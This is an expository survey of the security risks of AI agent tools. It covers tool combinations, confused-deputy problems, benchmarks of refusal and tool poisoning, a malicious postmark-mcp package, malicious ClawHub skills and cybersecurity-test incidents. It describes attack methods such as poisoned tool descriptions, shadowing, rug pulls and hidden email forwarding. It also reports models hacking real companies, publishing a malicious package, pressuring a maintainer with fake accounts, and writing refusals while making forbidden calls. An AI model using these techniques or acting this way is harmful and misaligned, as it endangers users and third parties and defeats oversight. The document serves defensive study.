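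In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its remote server now scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and blocks exposed secrets by default. This protects credentials, which have recognisable formats, but the scan would probably miss a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", drew a general rule from such attacks in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

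One tool can meet several of these conditions. A tool that reads email gives the agent access to private messages and lets anyone who knows the email address send text to the model. Data can leave inconspicuously, since even loading an image from an attacker's website can transmit data in the URL.

A change to an existing tool can also make an agent meet all three conditions. Suppose an agent reads web pages and private files, and its only other tool is `create_event`. If the calendar company changes the `attendees` argument to accept any email address, the agent can then send private text to a stranger in the title of an invitation.

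Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leak. Willison points out that vendors cannot do this for users who combine tools from different sources, as MCP encourages.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

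- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also covers an attack that deletes files without stealing them. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a malicious message telling it to forward the user's inbox. Its developer can stop the attack in three ways:

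| Properties kept | Restriction on the assistant |
|---|---|
| A and B | It sends email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |
| A and C | It has no access to private data or sensitive systems |
| B and C | It reads email only from trusted senders |

If the agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then giving up external communication before it opens internal systems. This change has to be one-way because malicious text from the web may still be in the context.

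The rule makes combinations of tools easier to review. A reviewer can label each tool with the properties it has and check whether the agent's tools together have all three, instead of examining every pair. Reviewers have to keep the labels up to date, because a new argument or new credentials can change a tool's properties. Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that it can fail if users approve actions without reading them.

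### How many combinations are dangerous?

Most pairs of tools, such as a calculator and a weather forecast, are harmless. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated the share of risky pairs among published skills. They took 1,520 skills from the ClawHub registry and used text patterns to detect eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network. They then checked for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities.

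By this measure, 869 of the skills (57.2%) each contained a forbidden combination by itself. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and in 22.25% of these pairs the two skills' capabilities together contained a forbidden combination.

Text patterns also match skills that only mention a capability, so two language models and a human reviewer examined 200 of the matches. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of the matches were real risks. That is about 4% of all pairs, assuming that when a pair matches several forbidden combinations, the matches are either all real or all false. The reviewer could see the models' verdicts and never overruled them when they agreed, so the human check was not fully independent.

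Although only about 4% of pairs are risky, ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would include about 1.8 risky pairs on average (45 pairs × 0.04). An eleventh skill would add ten pairs, about 0.4 of them risky on average. Users don't choose skills at random, and a few skills may account for many of the risky pairs, so real collections could have far more risky pairs or none. Most new tools may therefore be harmless in most combinations, but each one is still worth checking against the tools already installed.

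Wang and colleagues also tested whether a risky pair makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. They asked six models to download and run a file, varying only the skills described in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 of 18 with a risky pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, so the risky pair did not increase compliance. These models had no working tools, so the test measured their willingness to comply, not their ability to carry out the request. Stein draws the same distinction, saying that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave and its tools determine whether that tendency can lead to harmful actions.

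### The confused deputy

An older argument from computer security concerns whose permissions a program uses. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, because the company wanted it to record statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the debugging file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

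The compiler had the permission that made this possible, and the user supplied only a file name. Hardy writes that the code for saving debugging information was correct when Tymshare wrote it and "became wrong" when the compiler received the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent if someone gives one of its tools more access.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not specify whose authority it was using. The proposed solution replaces file names with "capabilities", which in this older sense are references that identify a file and grant access to it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and users without access to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

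In the GitHub demonstration, the agent is the deputy. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works with the user's account. The attacker could only post an issue, but the agent acted on it with the owner's access to private repositories.

A language model is even more exposed than Hardy's compiler. The compiler received the user's file name as a separate input, so a programmer could in principle have attached the right permission to it. A language model receives the developer's instructions, tool definitions, the user's request and tool results as one sequence of tokens. Vendors mark these parts and train models to treat them differently, but Willison notes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. An issue that begins "The owner has asked you to" may therefore have the same effect as a request from the owner.

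In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate the problem to information-flow integrity, the principle that untrusted data should not influence trusted operations. Applied strictly, this principle would prevent an agent from doing much useful work, since people ask it to read issues and decide what to do about them. Some newer designs try to separate instructions from data while keeping the agent useful.

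The confused deputy problem also shows why a read-only tool can be risky. Each pairing of a tool that returns text from outsiders with a tool that acts with the user's permissions gives an outsider a possible way to misuse those permissions. An agent with three tools of the first kind and four of the second has twelve such pairs. Adding another tool that reads outsiders' text creates four more, even though that tool cannot change anything itself.

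Narrower permissions limit the damage when an attacker deceives the model. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, proposes restricting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has read issues in a public repository then cannot open a private one in the same session. The restriction also prevents legitimate work across repositories, and it does not help if outsiders can post in a repository that contains private data.

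### Safety tests with a fixed set of tools

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they give it a particular set of tools and permissions. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, argued that a model's abilities can grow considerably after such a test. They reviewed published methods for improving finished models, including tools, prompts and agent software, and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

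CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the original model, and C′ is the amount needed to reach the improved score by training alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 20 for Toolformer on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, because it outperformed GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computing power. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the computing power of the original training. For WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, the gain was more than 13 on a question-answering test, and the fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the computing power of the original training.

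These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from different studies. A calculator also helps with fewer tasks than additional training does. But adding a tool has become easier since 2023, because it often no longer requires fine-tuning. SkillsBench showed that installing a skill can also have a large effect.

Developers cannot test every possible set of tools. Twenty optional tools allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets, before counting different permissions. Davidson and colleagues instead suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

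OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, similarly treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model may be able to do in real use, because the software around models and the methods for drawing out their abilities keep improving. Some of its risk tiers also take tools into account. For example, a model can reach the highest tier for biological risks if it could produce a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the right tools and laboratory equipment.

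One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends partly on where the company or its customers use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both "extensive access to sensitive assets" and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. The same model could meet this threshold inside Anthropic's research systems but not in a calendar application. Connecting a model to more sensitive systems could therefore bring it closer to the threshold even if the model itself doesn't change.

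The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it agree to update a model's safety report when something materially undermines their case for accepting its risks, and the code gives "access to additional tools" as an example. If the update results from a deliberate change to the model, they must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

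The code also calls for developers to test models under conditions that match their expected use, for example by adapting the tools, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). This works for tools a developer can foresee, but the developer has to judge which changes are material and will seldom know when a customer connects a payroll system or a user installs another MCP server.

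### Agents that already have a shell

A dedicated booking tool makes booking easier for an agent that can already book rooms through a command shell, but gives it no new ability. The closure in Spera's model therefore stays the same. This means a developer could test an agent with a shell and broad permissions and treat the result as a rough upper limit for the same model with narrower tools.

This argument does not hold for every tool. A payment tool may come with credentials that the shell lacks, and a tool that fetches outside messages may expose a previously isolated agent to its first prompt injection. An agent may also be able to do something in principle but fail in practice until it gets a better tool or a skill that explains the method. Where a new tool does add nothing, this is because the shell already gives the agent a very large action space.

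Replacing the shell with narrow tools can make the action space smaller, even if the number of tools rises from one to ten. An agent that can only create calendar events, read one folder and perform eight similar tasks cannot run arbitrary programs. This is consistent with Spera's result that adding capabilities never reduces an agent's reach, because replacing the shell also takes capabilities away. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes hiding a high-risk tool from the model until the task requires it and there is trusted evidence of authorisation.

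The benefit depends on removing the shell. If a company adds narrow tools but keeps the shell, the agent may make fewer mistakes because it has simpler ways to do common tasks, but an attacker can still try to make it use the shell. Narrow tools can also be dangerous in combination. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent only needed to be able to read issues, read private repositories and open a pull request.

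## Laboratory tests of unsafe tool use

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests check for refusal in the model's written replies. If refusals in chat don't carry over to tool calls, those tests are misleading about how an agent will behave when connected to a payment system or a patient database.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early test by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals, although the model refused the same requests in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the browser test, so the browser may not explain the whole difference.

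In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the tools. They took requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and gave them to eight open-weight models in several settings. In one, the models had no tools. In another, they could see the tools that would carry out the request but were told to answer in ordinary prose. In the last, they were told to use the tools. The table shows how often each model refused.

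| Model | Chat | Tools visible, prose requested | Tool use requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

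All eight models refused less often once the tools were visible. This step accounted for between 23% and 62% of each model's total decline in refusals. Telling a model that it was an agent, without showing it any tools, made little difference. The chat results were also a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but with tools one refused 9.6% of requests and the other 78.0%.

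Differences in method may explain part of the gap. A judge model assessed the chat replies, while software checked whether the agent had called the harmful tool. The instructions also differed slightly between settings. Rodríguez and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so models that reason before acting may behave differently.

They then looked for the cause in the models' internal activations. A pattern that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them fairly well when the models had tools, so the information that a request was harmful was still present. But when this signal was equally strong in both settings, the models refused in chat and often complied when they had tools, as if a request had to be more harmful before it led to a refusal.

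*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used identical prompts and varied only whether the model had a tool for transferring money. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. In one example, the model refused to move $2,000 without the tool, but with it made two transfers of $1,000. When the prompt presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, Llama 3.1 70B with the tool broke the rules in 85% of cases and Mistral 7B in 76%. Without the tool, Llama never suggested breaking them, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of cases in any category. Both models are old, and the comparison is somewhat uneven because a model without the tool can only give bad advice.

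### How many refusals carry over

A model that rarely refuses in chat has few refusals to lose. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, therefore counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Five open-weight models received 384 harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. D ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every call was unsafe, so its low D doesn't show good judgment. The tool-use versions of the requests named particular tools, which may have encouraged the models to call them.

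A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced D from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six commercial and open-weight models, all current in February 2026, by requesting protected data such as patient records. Many of the prompts also used known tricks for getting around refusals. With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

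Some models refused in writing and made the forbidden call in the same run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 gave 266 written refusals but also made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, this happened 219 times across the six models, in about 5% of runs. That count may be too high because software blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs, and a model that reports a blocked call may write that it cannot help, which looks like a refusal.

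Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same combination in seven small open-weight models, where a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests. The models' only tool fetched a web page, so the calls themselves did no damage. Counting calls also misses harmful answers that a model gives without using the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2% of them, mostly from what it had learned in training.

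Nawal and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tools in the training examples. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still used the tool for harmless requests. So refusal training in chat can carry over to tool calls, though some harmful calls remained in all three cases.

Tools have a smaller effect when they only help a model examine a request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested 11 image-reading models with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text in a picture. With the tools, the rate at which models failed to refuse harmful requests rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

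A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture had nearly the same effect as a real one, so the increase does not seem to come from what the tools returned. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results, and repeating the request just before the final answer did make the models refuse more often. Runs with more tool calls also had more failures, but this is weaker evidence because a model that refuses at once makes no calls.

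### Harm that nobody mentions

In all the tests above, something in the request itself should have made the model stop. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 600 office tasks in which the request and every page are harmless by themselves. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the hot tub is at 40 °C, and according to another, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agents worked through a web browser, a general-purpose tool.

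Qwen3.8-27B and flagship models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user's request included a sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact, and those that reasoned often wrote down the conflict but confirmed the booking anyway.

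Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did far better, making harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they did less overall. In three of the five configurations of these models, the agent completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks. But GPT-6.1-sol at its low reasoning setting made harmful bookings in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks, so an agent can avoid most of this harm and still be useful.

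### Tool poisoning

An attacker can also make an agent do harm when the user has asked for nothing harmful. One way is tool poisoning, in which the attacker places instructions for the model in a tool's definition. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the security company Invariant Labs disclosed this attack on 6 April 2025. A poisoned definition can reach the model before the agent has called any tool, whereas in the GitHub demonstration the attacker's text reached the model in a tool's result.

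The simplest attack uses a tool whose description misleads the model. For example, a unit converter's description might present reading a private file as a necessary first step, and the tool might take an extra argument for the file's contents. When the user asks for a conversion, the agent reads the file and sends its contents to the attacker's server in an apparently normal call. The program behind the tool may only convert units and store what it receives.

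In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. For example, the same converter's description could include a false rule about where to send email. The agent would then misuse a trustworthy email tool, even if the user never asks for a conversion. This works because the host puts definitions from different servers into the same context, where the model may apply one server's rule to tools from all of them.

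The attacker can also begin with a harmless tool and change it after the user has approved it, which is often called a rug pull. For example, if someone bought the calendar company, the new owner could add a malicious instruction to `create_event`. A model without a record of the old definition receives the same text as it would if the tool had been malicious from the start. The change helps the attacker even if it makes the model no easier to deceive, because anyone who reviewed the tool before installation saw nothing wrong.

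All these attacks exploit the fact that the model reads text the user doesn't see. Applications often show users a tool's name and a short summary but give the model the full description. Guo and colleagues implemented a range of attacks and found that those involving files were more likely to succeed, because agents could handle files without asking the user but usually needed approval to run code.

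### MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) was the first large benchmark of tool poisoning, with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. In each case, the model received the definitions of a real server's tools and one poisoned tool, followed by an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful if the model produced a call to a legitimate tool that served the attacker's purpose, such as reading a private key or changing an email's recipient. Calls to the poisoned tool itself did not count, although they could also be dangerous.

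The tests covered 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, giving 20 settings. Attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused outright most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instruction and done what the user asked.

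Attacks that changed an argument in a tool call the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. Attacks that added an unrelated action to a request for another tool succeeded 26.7% of the time. A changed recipient may be harder for a model to recognise as an attack because the user did ask it to send an email.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their results for the Qwen3 family support this for reasoning, but less clearly for size:

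| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. The 14-billion-parameter model was the least vulnerable, and the largest model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter one. Some attacks on weak models may have failed because the models couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions, which often required an extra tool call with the right arguments.

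These percentages assume that the user has already connected the malicious tool. For an ordinary user, the risk is

P(harm) = P(malicious tool connected) × P(attack succeeds, given that it is connected)

MCPTox measures only how often attacks succeed once a poisoned tool is installed, averaged over attacks that its developers designed. Installing a poisoned tool could be very rare, since Kraishan's scan of published servers found no suspected poisoning. However, an attacker whose tool is installed can choose the attack that works best on a particular model, so the average may understate the danger to that model's users.

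### Are newer models more resistant?

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models for *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). They ran 45 attack scenarios on each model in each of twelve software set-ups, mostly popular kits for building agents, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the agents execute their tool calls. They planted a secret in a folder the agent could read and set up a server to record anything sent to the attacker.

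Attacks succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the combinations that produced a verdict. The secret reached the attacker's server in only 255 of these, but that figure understates the danger because about half of the successes involved a call to a malicious tool that was a stand-in and could not send anything. Success depended far more on the model than on the software. The average success rate was between 23% and 26% in nine of the twelve software set-ups, but across models it ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

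| Developer | Earlier model | Attack success | Later model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |

Resistance has clearly improved in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave in to 1.5% of the attacks and explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), citing the poisoned description. Every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. GPT-5.5, the only proprietary OpenAI model tested, gave in to 12.4%. Newer models from Mistral and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors, so resistance doesn't improve automatically as models become more capable. Shaikh and Montaruli think developers' investment in safety training most likely explains the differences.

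In four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injected instruction, it described the instruction as a prompt injection before making the tool call.

Some of the low rates are hard to interpret. For Claude Fable 5, the provider's content filter blocked many runs before the model produced any output, and the 0.4% excludes these runs. Counting every run without a verdict as a successful attack would raise the rate to 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is more puzzling, because attacks on a model of the same name succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox. The two benchmarks use different attacks and measure success differently, so comparisons within one benchmark are much more reliable than comparisons between the two. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not check how well each model completed the tasks without an attack, so R1 may have resisted the attacks or may simply have used the tools badly.

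The scenarios also draw on published attack techniques, which developers may have used in training. A model could do well because it has seen similar attacks, but do worse against new ones.

Better resistance to suspicious wording also does little against a malicious tool that models call simply because it is available. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in attacks through tools that websites offer to agents. When the attack relied on how the description presented the tool, the average success rate was lower for the newer models in three conditions, for example 59% compared with 74%, and the same in two others. When the tool only had to be available, the older models called it every time, and the newer ones called it 94% of the time in one condition and 100% in another.

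## Incident reports from deployed and test systems

In the laboratory tests, researchers chose the tools, the attacks and the measure of success. Incident reports describe failures that nobody planned as an experiment, so they can reveal causes of harm that benchmarks leave out. One such cause is a change to a tool's code that no model could detect, however well trained it was to resist malicious instructions.

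### A one-line change to an email package

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as invoices and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an official MCP server for it on GitHub. According to Koi, a software security company, an independent developer copied the server's code and published it on npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. The package worked properly up to version 1.0.15.

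The postmark-mcp package let agents send email in their users' names. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address linked to the developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September 2025.

Koi reports that nothing else in the package changed, so the tool definition contained no suspicious instruction for the model to notice. A user who checked every call before approving it would have seen only the intended recipient, because the program added the second address afterwards.

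Koi's software flagged the new version, and its researchers then found the added line. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the update. On 26 September, a public database of malicious packages recorded that the package had turned malicious in version 1.0.16 (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)). The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already installed could still forward their users' email.

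It is much less certain how many people the change affected. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% of them were in active use, each by a different organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi had no data on how many organisations used the package or how much email they sent with it. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643. This is barely more than Koi's weekly figure of 1,500, so the package cannot have been downloaded at that rate for long. Some downloads were probably automated or repeated, and anyone who stayed on an older version was unaffected. Koi names no victims, and the number of stolen emails is unknown.

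The developer's motive is also unknown. Koi describes the developer both as a reputable programmer who turned against users and as an impersonator who copied an official product. Both could be true, but they suggest that users made different mistakes. Some may have trusted this developer because of the earlier versions, while others may have thought they were installing Postmark's own server.

### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

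OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Its users can add skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

OpenClaw describes skills as code that runs with access to the agent's tools and data. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's permissions. A malicious skill can therefore use any account the agent is logged in to.

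At the beginning of February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills claimed to summarise YouTube videos, track cryptocurrency wallets or connect the agent to Gmail. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own software, to catch people who mistyped it. The attack usually went as follows:

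1. The user installs a skill with professional-looking documentation.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" tells the user to install another program first.
3. On Windows, the program comes in a password-protected archive, which virus scanners cannot look inside. On a Mac, the user has to paste in a command that downloads the program from the attacker's server.
4. The program steals passwords and other private data. The Mac version also takes browser data, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

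This attack can succeed without deceiving the model, because the user follows the instructions. An agent with a command shell might also follow them for the user, but Koi does not report how often that happened.

The six skills outside the campaign used other methods. Three offered a fake login tool. Two others worked as search tools for a prediction market, but each search also ran a hidden command that gave the attacker control of the computer. The last was advertised as a weather tool but sent the agent's credentials file to an outside address.

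By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 11.9% to less than 8% because the marketplace had grown quickly. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate, by the security company Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. A few people can therefore account for much of the total, and the malicious share of the skills users install may be very different from the malicious share of those published. Koi does not estimate how many users lost data.

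OpenClaw responded in February by checking every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal compares a fingerprint of the skill's files with its records. If it has no earlier analysis, a language model reads the instructions and scripts and reports what the code does. ClawHub approves skills that pass, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and repeats the scan every day.

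OpenClaw acknowledges that a skill can pass the scan and still be unsafe. A skill that tells an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful may contain no recognisable malware. ClawHavoc's skills also kept the harmful program on other websites, where an attacker could replace it without changing the skill. The scan looks for skills that download outside code, but a reviewer must then tell malicious prerequisites from the many legitimate ones. Koi later included fake security scanners in its count of new malicious skills, but did not report how many appeared after OpenClaw's checks began or how many the checks had blocked.

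### Test agents with an unintended internet connection

An agent can also do harm when nobody has tampered with its tools. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by breaking into a machine on a simulated network. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed the misconfiguration.

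The open connection greatly expanded what the models could do. A program that scans networks or tries passwords is fairly safe when it can reach only invented companies, but with an open connection it can reach real ones. A reviewer could not have learned from the models' instructions that the connection was open, because they described the intended set-up rather than the actual one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and Anthropic added the fourth in September.

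| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
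| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Concluded that the internet was simulated and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognised that the target was real and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online and wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. It used basic methods to get in, took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. The exposed database contained several hundred rows of production data.

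Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to find money or cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it used a disposable email service. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent back that company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database.

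PyPI's own security systems removed the package. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found the first three incidents only because it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's agents. That search missed some runs with internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and has published the Mythos 5 transcript.

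### Why the models carried on

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers tested how the models behaved when restarted from points in the original transcripts, with edits that made the situation clearer.

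When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown a single tool result from the incident, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during its long task. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that allowed it to continue. The false statement about internet access may have contributed, but it doesn't explain why clearer evidence changed the model's behaviour so little.

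Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so Anthropic instead added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The model then attacked much less often. None of the original instructions stated which systems the models could attack. In July, Anthropic thought that clearly stated limits would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether, but its published results do not include a direct test of this.

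In the July report, the internal research model decided to stop its attack. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original decision is less reassuring than it looked.

### The UK test and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, when it gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. Here, the models had internet access by design, so that they could download tools, and UK AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

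In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but noted that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped some of the attempts.

The instructions did not forbid the models from using the internet in this way or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved similarly in some runs where it had the information it needed.

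*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested what would have made the model stop. During a long task, an agent's software may replace the earlier conversation with a summary to save space in the context. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the tool results, so the model could not do real harm.

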